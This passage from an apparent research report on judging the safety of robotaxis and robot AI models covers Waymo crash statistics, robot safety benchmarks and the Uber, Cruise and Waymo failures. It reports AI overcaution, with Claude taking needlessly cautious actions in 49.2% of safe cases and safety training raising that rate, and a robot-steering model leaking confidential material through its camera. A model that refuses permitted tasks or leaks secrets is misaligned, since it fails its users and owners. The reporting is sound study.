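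Insurance claims show a similar result and are better evidence of responsibility, since insurers normally pay when their customer is liable. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, covered 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with human drivers in recent cars with modern driver assistance.

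Understanding AI read the reports on 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one crash involved a moving Waymo hitting someone when it could plausibly share the blame. In that crash, the Waymo braked from 17 to 6 mph before striking a child near a school in Santa Monica. Most of Waymo's other possible mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In Arizona, for example, a Waymo remained on a teenager's foot for more than eight minutes.

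*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) checks the pattern by comparing the mix of crash types instead of using mileage. It covers every company that files federal reports, and its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as Waymo's, but it can't show how often any company's vehicles crash.

Critics dispute how much this evidence shows. Koopman thinks Waymo overstates its claims and expects that it will be years before anyone knows the net effect at scale. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, adds that even if robotaxis are safer, there are many better ways to make roads safer. That argument supports spending public money on those alternatives, but it is a weak reason to keep a safer car off the road.

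The choice of comparison group is a more serious problem. The average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, while a robotaxi often replaces a sober professional. The campaign group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have more crashes with serious injuries than New York's existing for-hire fleet, but Miller (2026) says this is simply wrong. Waymo says that no public data exist for a proper comparison with taxi drivers. By a rough calculation, if careful drivers had only half as many crashes as the benchmark, Waymo's reduction would fall to about 90% for serious injuries and 64% for all injuries, which is still a large advantage.

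### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles that would take.

Let r be the human death rate per mile. If a driverless car is no better than that, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−rn). Testers can rule out such a car with 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%:

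e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A single death raises the requirement, because the testers then have to rule out a bad car that had no more than one death by luck. If m stands for rn, they need e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, so m is 4.74. For two deaths, m is 6.30. NHTSA (2026) puts the American death rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025. In *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, Potter reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The table gives the distance needed in millions of miles.

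| Human deaths per 100 million miles | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (2013) | 275 | 435 | 578 |
| 1.10 (2025) | 272 | 431 | 572 |
| 1.02 (first half of 2026) | 294 | 465 | 617 |

Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance that, with no deaths, would have been enough to show a death rate below the 2025 national rate. But at least two people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, dates the first fatal collision to January 2025. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and another car then hit the motorcyclist. At the national rate, human drivers would average three deaths over Waymo's distance and would have two or fewer about 43% of the time, so the deaths so far are almost no evidence of whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous than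 human drivers.

The national rate is also a poor benchmark. It includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, whereas the calculation above counts both deaths entirely against Waymo. A fairer test would use the local rate at which vehicles are involved in fatal crashes.

A much safer car is easier to recognise. A car that causes one fifth as many deaths per mile as human drivers would have a 75% chance of passing the test, which allows no more than one death in 431 million miles. A car that is only 20% safer than human drivers would have an 11% chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) also recommends a method designed for small numbers of deaths, because the bell-curve approximation used in earlier estimates is inaccurate for them.

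By Kalra and Paddock's method, a car that is only 10% safer would have to drive about 22 billion miles for a reasonable chance of proving it from deaths. One of Kalra's two studies recommends releasing the car when it is 10% safer, but the other implies that no test drive can establish that it is. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a regulator could confirm a 10% reduction in reported injuries within a few hundred million miles, but would then have to assume that deaths fall along with them.

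Waymo offers some evidence for that assumption. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not drive enough test miles to prove their cars safe before releasing them. A test fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years of continuous driving to cover 275 million miles. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it can cover that distance in about 16 months. It can do this only because it has already released its cars, which makes the people who share the road with them part of the test.

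### Failure rates too low to test

Software researchers reached a stricter version of this result in the early 1990s. Aviation engineers may require that a critical system fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. Under the 3/r rule, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single machine. A fleet of 1,000 taxis driving 20 hours a day would need about 410 years.

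Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked for a way around this. Engineers can extrapolate from the falling failure rate as they fix mistakes, but they have to extrapolate far beyond the data. They can calculate the benefit of having two different systems do the same job, but only if they know how often both fail together. They can also point to good engineering practice, though nobody knows how to convert it into a failure rate. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini describe how each argument ran into limits as the requirements became stricter.

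Human drivers set a much lower standard than this. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.6 million hours. A large fleet can test a car against that rate in a few years, but it could not show within anyone's lifetime that the car is as reliable as critical aircraft systems should be.

### How prior evidence shortens the test

The 3/r rule leaves out everything the testers knew about the car before it started driving. Conservative Bayesian inference uses that knowledge while assuming as little as possible. The testers state how confident they are that the car meets an ambitious target, and the calculation then uses the least favourable set of detailed beliefs that fits this statement.

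Suppose the testers are 90% confident, from design analysis, simulations and track tests, that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate r. In the least favourable case, a good car has a rate of exactly r/10 and a bad car is only just worse than human drivers, which makes the two hard to tell apart. The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1. After n miles without a death they have grown to

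9 × e^(0.9rn).

95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. At the 2025 death rate, that takes about 75 million miles instead of 272 million. If someone dies during testing, the requirement rises to about 308 million miles, provided the testers also assume that a good car's death rate is at least r/10.

The saving depends almost entirely on the starting confidence. At 60%, the testers need 256 million miles, and at 50% they need 297 million, which is more than with the ordinary rule. To justify starting at 90% rather than 60%, the maker has to present a safety case, which sets out its evidence and explains how it supports the claim. An early verdict from the crash record therefore still depends on the maker's internal argument.

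Prior evidence can also limit the danger during the first miles. Strigini (2025) recommends backing up the main claim with a weaker one that would hold even if the main claim were wrong. Imagine a maker that is 90% sure its taxi has less than one accident in 10 million trips. If the maker knows nothing about how the taxi would perform should that claim be wrong, the risk on the first trip could be as high as one in ten. If a separate lidar monitor guarantees no more than one accident in 10,000 trips whatever else goes wrong, the risk is at most about one in 100,000.

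### New software and new cities

Waymo's 271.3 million miles include many versions of its software, and an update can invalidate evidence from earlier ones. This matters less for common injuries, because new evidence accumulates quickly. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week and have about three injury crashes in that time, while human drivers would have about fifteen over the same distance. If an update made the taxis as dangerous as human drivers, the count would probably show it within a week or two, though only after people had been hurt. Deaths are too rare for this check, since even at the human rate the fleet would have about one every 23 weeks.

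The record also applies only to the conditions in which Waymo collected it. None of the cities in the comparison has much snow, and the figures exclude freeways. Waymo's best counterargument is that its results have held up as it expanded. Waymo (2026) reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes over more than 220 million miles when it included Atlanta for the first time, and the reduction was the same three months later. This makes success in another warm American city more likely, but it is much weaker evidence that the cars would do as well in Boston in January.

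### People the average can hide

Koopman and Widen warned that a positive risk balance can hide a shift of risk from one group to another, such as onto pedestrians. Waymo's record shows no such shift onto the groups it counts, since injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Smaller groups are harder to check. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure. Human drivers would then have injured about one wheelchair user over the distance Waymo drove. If the taxis injured wheelchair users three times as often, about three of the seven injured pedestrians in the table would be wheelchair users, and the reduction for pedestrians as a whole would still be 93%. A maker would have to test for this deliberately, for example with dummies in wheelchairs.

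Injury counts also miss dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 over school bus violations in Austin, and a regulator who watched only the injury rate would have had to wait until a child was hit before acting. Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis one incident at a time for reasons like this, even if that isn't the best way to save lives.

Still, the crash record is the only direct evidence of what happens to people. A safety case is a prediction that a taxi will avoid pedestrians, whereas 7 injury crashes against an expected 93 show how well it did. The count also includes injuries from hazards that no engineer thought of, so an injured person in a dark coat is counted even if nobody listed dark coats as a hazard. If engineers predicted few injuries in a safety case and the fleet had many, the safety case would be wrong.

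A good record is weaker evidence about rare disasters. The Nimrod safety case relied on 30 years of flying, but a Nimrod still caught fire. A robotaxi fleet's record has a similar weakness because all the cars can fail together. In April 2026 the Chinese service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly across Wuhan, leaving cars stopped even on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Two months earlier, Apollo Go had reported more than 118 million driverless miles.

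### Machines without a record

Waymo's record is little evidence of how safe other companies' cars are. American companies have to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. Tesla also redacts most of the important details from its crash reports, according to Understanding AI. China publishes no crash data for robotaxis, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates there either.

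Testing can at least identify a bad system quickly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system demonstrated 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Rejecting a system like that doesn't take 275 million miles of driving. But a system that passes such tests might still be several times more dangerous than a human driver.

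Humanoid robots lack even a benchmark. Traffic authorities have recorded crashes and miles for decades, so driverless cars can be compared with human drivers, but there is no comparable benchmark for a robot that carries boxes in a warehouse or helps someone out of bed. Employers may report injuries, but the count means little without the hours the robots worked and the rate at which people doing the same job injure each other. The 3/r rule can't be applied until someone collects both, because the hours supply n and the human injury rate supplies r.

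## The model-centred view: train the robot's model to be safe

A household robot with no fence and no injury record could still be fairly safe if it recognised what might hurt people. Supporters of the model-centred view want to build that judgement into the robot's learned model. They argue that a general-purpose robot will meet too many situations for engineers to list every hazard or install a guard against each one. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has said that safety becomes more pressing as robots enter more kinds of situation, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*.

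*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term semantic safety for the common-sense rules a robot needs. For example, the robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy or point a knife at a person.

### Action safety and decision safety

Action safety concerns the movement itself. The robot must not strike anyone or press too hard, and speed limits and separation distances help prevent this. Decision safety concerns whether the movement is right in its context. An arm can put a soft toy on a hot stove without breaking any of those limits.

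Neither kind of safety guarantees the other. A robot that recognises every hot stove may still knock over a child on its way across the kitchen.

### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot foundation model that produces motor commands directly. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, describes a common way to build one. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They reassign its least-used tokens to represent movements. Operators then steer a robot by remote control through many tasks while the developers record the images, instructions and movements. The developers then train the model to predict the operator's next movement.

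The result is a probability distribution, π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, x), where aₜ is the movement at step t, o≤ₜ is everything the robot has observed so far, and x is the instruction. In the *HazardArena* experiments (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), each movement consisted of seven numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper. On the real robot arm, the model ran twice a second.

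Training on recordings of an operator makes the model more likely to reproduce the operator's movements. It does not teach the model which instructions are acceptable, because the recordings mostly show ordinary tasks going well. The original model may have learned to refuse harmful requests, but only in words, because the movement tokens did not yet represent movements.

The Institute, a nonprofit that wants more researchers to work on robot models, therefore doubts that safeguards designed for chatbots will work on robots. In its experiments, it found that a VLA retains some of the concepts it learned from language, but how these combine with the new movements remains poorly understood. It estimates that companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to build such models, while dedicated funding for their safety is close to zero. The estimate excludes what companies such as Google DeepMind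 spend on safety internally, and the Institute is itself raising money for this work.

The white paper also states that developers don't let language models control robots directly, because the models perform poorly. That is already out of date. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an NVIDIA evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, completed far more robot tasks than a specialised VLA, although each call took about 285 times as long. Other robots divide the work between two models. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind's reasoning model plans the steps and a VLA carries out the movements. In such a robot, the part that judges the request still works in language.

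### Rules from hospital records

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models recognise physical danger. For part of the first benchmark, Sermanet and colleagues used a language model to turn reports from American emergency departments into everyday scenes with safe and unsafe instructions. For another part, they used image software to add dangers to photographs of homes and offices. The model being tested then classified instructions as undesirable or not, and the researchers compared its answers with those of human raters.

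They also generated written rules, which they call a robot constitution, and put them in the model's instructions. A language model wrote a rule against each danger, looked for a situation where the rule would give the wrong result, and amended the rule. For example, Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which would rule out life-saving surgery. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

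The rules helped only modestly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human raters 83.6% of the time without rules, 87.7% with 128 generated rules (about 298,000 characters), and 88.8% with two short rules based on the idea of a good person. The long rules did better than the short ones only when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad. Agreement then fell to 80.9% with the long rules and 61.3% with the short ones. Detailed rules therefore seem most useful when the model's own judgement is unreliable. But they can also misfire, as in a live demonstration where the model objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items.

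In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on a second version of the benchmark. Given a written scene, the leading models identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse when they had to judge what an action would do, and most did much worse with video. They also had trouble applying a particular robot's limits. For example, a model had to point out the objects in a picture that a robot could safely pick up if its arms could lift 10 kilograms each. Across all tests of this kind, the models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

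### The same movement with a knife

Chen and colleagues tested whether a VLA that has learned a safe task will also carry out a dangerous version of it. They built pairs of tasks that require nearly the same movement, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife, and trained four VLAs on the safe tasks only. As the models became more skilled at these, they also completed more of the dangerous ones.

The team repeated the test on a real arm with π₀, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, using a soft mannequin as the baby and harmless substitutes for the hazards. For a second version of the model, they added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot began a dangerous task, then withdrew. The table shows how often each version completed the tasks in 100 attempts at each instruction.

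| Dangerous task | Safe version, ordinary training | Dangerous version, ordinary training | Safe version, refusals added | Dangerous version, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand a dangerous object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Insert an object into a power outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette unsafely | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
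| Throw away valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

In simulation, π₀ reached the point of pushing an object into a power outlet in 80% of attempts, compared with 78% for the harmless slot. When it failed to finish, it had usually fumbled, so the gap between 46.0% and 39.6% is not a sign of caution.

The drop to 0.4% is the best evidence for the model-centred view, because the robot became much safer and remained about as useful. Still, two completions in 500 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%. More importantly, the refusal demonstrations came from the same set of scenarios as the tests, and someone had already listed knives, outlets and cleaning products as dangerous. Supporters want safe models because nobody can write a complete list of hazards, but this experiment doesn't show that π₀ would refuse a task involving a hazard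 that wasn't on the list.

Chen and colleagues suspect that such models contain knowledge of the hazards but that it doesn't affect the robot's movements. When they asked a separate vision-language model to judge the tasks, it identified every electrical and fire hazard. That result doesn't show whether the robots' own models contain the same knowledge, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

The Physical AI Safety Institute reports a related test by Sharrock and colleagues with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. Claude was steering a robot when a user asked for confidential material. It photographed the material with the robot's camera and gave the user the picture, although it refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. The Institute concludes that the refusal was a shallow habit tied to one setting. This is a single early demonstration, but it extends the concern to models that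 still reason in language. People can also deliberately manipulate robot models into harmful actions.

### How current models perform

Zhu and colleagues tested six leading models from autumn 2026 on RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks for a robot arm. Some instructions were harmful in themselves. Other tasks were dangerous because of the arm's route, as when a laptop stood between a cup and its coaster, or because something changed partway through, as when a cat jumped into the laundry basket where the arm was about to put a dumbbell. The team counted a run as harmful if the arm caused damage or came close to it, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand.

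The harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The highest rate equals ten in thirteen, so it probably comes from the physical tasks, where one task changes the rate by almost eight percentage points. The tasks were chosen to be dangerous, so these figures don't predict how often a robot would do harm in an ordinary kitchen.

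In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models' judgement without any movement. They showed generated scenes to the models and asked what a robot should do next: go ahead, refuse, ask a question, proceed with precautions, correct its own mistake or call a person. An answer counted only if the response, the reason and the proposed next step were all acceptable. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1% on 1,092 single images and 61.5% on 540 sequences.

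Most of the remaining answers were not reckless. Claude never approved a harmful goal, and it went ahead on only 4.6% of the single images that called for a refusal, a question or precautions. But when the right answer was to go ahead, it did something more cautious 49.2% of the time. A robot that behaved like this would irritate its owner, who might look for a way to switch the caution off.

Safety training can increase unnecessary caution. Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 examples, which raised its score on sequences from 13.1% to 27.4% and cut its approval of harmful goals there from 13.9% to zero. But its unnecessary caution on safe sequences rose from 47.4% to 71.9%. The low scores on both benchmarks show that current training leaves much to fix, but not that better training would fail.

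### Simulated kitchens and real delays

Most of these tests use simulation or generated pictures, because researchers can't ethically put a real child next to a robot with a knife. Results may change in either direction on real hardware. The effect that Chen and colleagues found in simulation also appeared on their real robot arm, but Zhu and colleagues found that some models that had worked smoothly in simulated scenes became overcautious in similar scenes with a real person present.

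Many tests also pause the environment while the model computes its next action. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) keeps a simulated city moving during that time, so an action that was safe when the model observed the scene could be dangerous by the time the model acted. Eight vision-language models completed most of their tasks, but in the hardest setting only 0.7% of runs finished without a safety event.

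Speed and judgement are hard to combine. Jindal and colleagues found that models of every size made safer choices when they had more time to reason, and that small, fast models generally scored lower than large ones. Yet robots often need small models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model that runs on the robot, which avoids delays and lost connections. A planner could consider the instruction carefully before the robot moves, but that wouldn't help with hazards that appear during the movement, such as a cat jumping into the basket.

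### What the camera cannot show

Whether an action does harm can depend on ownership, purpose and consent, which even better sensors would not detect. A robot that throws away a ring may be destroying someone's property or following the owner's wishes, and the action looks the same in both cases. This may be why the separate judge in Chen and colleagues' study caught none of the property hazards. Likewise, photographing a confidential document is harmless if the person asking is entitled to read it.

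A robot can ask a person for help when it is uncertain. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says that ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind introduced in July 2026, measures whether a reasoning model does this. But a thief can claim to own a ring, and a robot that asked about every object would be useless. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Sermanet and colleagues' model refused to cut an egg because of a rule against harming living things. They treat this as a moral question on which people differ, so they want people to review and adapt the rules for each place.

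### One mistake across a fleet

Robots of the same kind usually run copies of one model, with the same weights (the numbers set during training). Suppose a company launches a cleaning product that looks like a soft drink, and 1,000 households buy a bottle. If a different person puts the shopping away in each household, each with an independent 1% chance of putting the bottle in the fridge, about ten bottles end up there. If 1,000 robots running the same model do it instead, and there is a 1% chance that the model misjudges the bottle, most likely no robot makes the mistake, but there is a 1% chance that all of them do.

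The average is ten bottles either way, but only the robots could put 1,000 bottles in fridges on the same day. Real robots would vary more, since kitchens and camera angles differ. Shared weights also have an advantage, because one update can fix the mistake in every home once the maker has found it and retested a corrected model.

### What a fence cannot judge

Supporters can fairly reply that conventional guards don't take context into account. A force limit won't stop an arm from gently handing a baby a knife, and neither will a runtime monitor that checks only for collisions. A model that recognises most such hazards protects against them much better than these guards do.

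A model trained to be safe need not replace the guards. Google DeepMind combines the two, and Parada describes a layered approach that includes traditional physical safety measures. Hansen and Xu report that the reasoning model halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear. This behaviour is useful as an extra layer, but around a fixed workspace a light curtain can do the same job with a failure rate that engineers can calculate.

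Good benchmark scores also don't show that a particular robot is safe in a particular place. *From bits to atoms* concludes that specialised work requires knowledge of the field as well as general common sense. A robot on a hospital ward, for instance, has to know which tubes it must never move. *ARC* (2026), which promotes its own certification scheme, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but doesn't establish what a given robot may do at a given site. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the documentation for its model, forbids customers to use the model for safety-critical applications, including healthcare and transport.

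## Would a safety case have caught the known accidents?

Investigators and regulators have documented a few failures of driverless cars in enough detail to test all four views against them. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. Waymo recalled its software six times between May 2025 and November 2026, mostly over behaviour that hurt nobody. None of these failures began with a broken brake or sensor, so an analysis limited to functional safety would probably have missed them.

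### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with changing labels

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber's software was driving at about 45 mph, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The table shows how the software interpreted her from then on.

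| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
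| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software's prediction of an object's path depended on how it labelled the object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Herzberg's earlier positions would have shown her moving sideways towards the car's lane, but the software discarded them whenever her label changed. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

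The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed it to suppress braking for one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. Nothing alerted the operator when that second began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

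A rough calculation suggests that discarding Herzberg's tracking history mattered more than suppressing the braking for one second. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 mph. If the brakes had instantly reached the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph. But the software also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph. The car could have stopped if the software had predicted her path correctly when it first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact. It was then about 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop, even with the gradual braking.

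A hazard analysis should have covered how the car responds to an object whose label keeps changing and to people who cross away from a crosswalk. Engineers could have identified both hazards without knowing about the crash. Uber's cars had driven the same 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, so the engineers could have searched recordings of those drives for unstable labels.

In practice, Uber's safeguard was the operator, whom prosecutors later charged. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for assessing risk inadequately and failing to supervise its operators. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that the testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

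A good safety case would have required evidence that operators watch the road, whereas a poor one could have assumed that the operator would intervene. Uber could have collected that evidence because a camera filmed its operators, but the company rarely checked the recordings.

The Uber crash provides the best evidence for containment. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors. Uber also could not have just left the system on, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. But Uber did make Volvo's braking available after the crash, so these conflicts were solvable.

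There was no warning of this crash in Uber's record. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the Uber. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. But the engineers already knew about this crash when they revised the software, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle another unusual pedestrian.

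### San Francisco, 2023: a pull-over with someone under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard but still ran her over. After stopping, it drove forward again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet (The Verge, *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*).

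Cruise said in its recall notice that the taxi moved a second time because the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to clear the lane. The correct response was to stay still. The taxi therefore carried out a minimal risk manoeuvre as designed, but after misidentifying what had hit it and where.

The hazard analysis should have included the question of where a person is after the car has hit them. A human driver normally gets out and looks, so a company that removes the driver has to give that task to a sensor or to remote staff. The question covers every way a person can end up under a car, so engineers didn't need to foresee this exact sequence, and it would be unfair to expect them to have foreseen a second car throwing someone sideways into the taxi.

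A runtime monitor would have helped only if it had kept the taxi still until somebody had checked underneath. One that responded to danger by pulling over would have made things worse. But a taxi that stays stopped in a live lane after every minor bump may cause another crash, which is why pulling over seemed sensible. Better training might have helped the taxi classify impacts more accurately, although developers have few recordings of people trapped under cars.

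The crash record could hardly have revealed the defect in advance. Cruise estimated that a similar collision might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million. A count of injured pedestrians would also have missed the dragging, because this crash would add one to the total with or without it.

Regulators also nearly missed it. Cruise employees showed officials a video the next day, but none of them mentioned the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing that part. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. No method of judging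 safety works if the maker withholds the facts, and a safety case is especially vulnerable because the maker writes it.

### Waymo's recalls and the school buses

Waymo's failures are more frequent and much less harmful. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that American law requires a recall notice even for a defect the company has already fixed. A Waymo recall therefore usually means a software update rather than a trip to a garage. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) also mentions recalls over towed vehicles and poles. The table lists the recalls since May 2025.

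| Recall | Behaviour | Vehicles | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | At least seven low-speed crashes, no injuries |
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | No collisions |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes | 3,791 | An empty car entered a flooded lane, no injuries |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries, no collisions listed |
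| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries, no collisions or injuries |
| November 2026 | Moved off after losing sight of a police officer | 4,488 | One collision |

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped correctly, then drove on while the signals were still active. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation that the cars already had a feature to keep them from delaying buses and other priority vehicles, and that a software release in August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting behind a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off.

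Perception and braking both worked, but the car put not obstructing the bus, a reasonable rule in itself, ahead of staying stopped for it. Before the release, engineers should have asked which existing features used the predictions and whether each still behaved safely. Replaying recorded school bus stops with the new software would probably have exposed the problem. So would a simple runtime monitor that kept the car stationary until the stop arm folded back, since the car had already recognised the bus.

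Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, before anyone had issued a citation for this behaviour. The company finished installing the fix 56 days later. By then, according to a letter from the Austin school district quoted by Michigan Public (2025), one car had driven past a bus while a student was still in the road. Waymo replied in its filing that the sensors for detecting pedestrians remained fully functional.

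The fix did not end the violations. The Washington Times reports that the district had counted 19 by 20 November, five of them after Waymo told it the software was up to date. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a later case with a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Better prediction software would not have prevented this. To catch it, a hazard analysis would have had to treat the assistant as part of the system and cover the effects of a wrong answer.

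On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix, though Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Violations may still have become less frequent after the fix, because the faulty release was on the road for about two months, while almost a year had passed since the repair.

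CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo also says it does better around school buses than human drivers, who had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year in the Austin district. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. Waymo's claim may well be true, but checking it requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

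### Closed freeway lanes and a hidden officer

The freeway failures are harder to excuse, because Waymo had several warnings. In April 2024, six of its cars got stuck in a coned-off road beside a freeway ramp in San Francisco (*Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp*, The San Francisco Standard, 2024). In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

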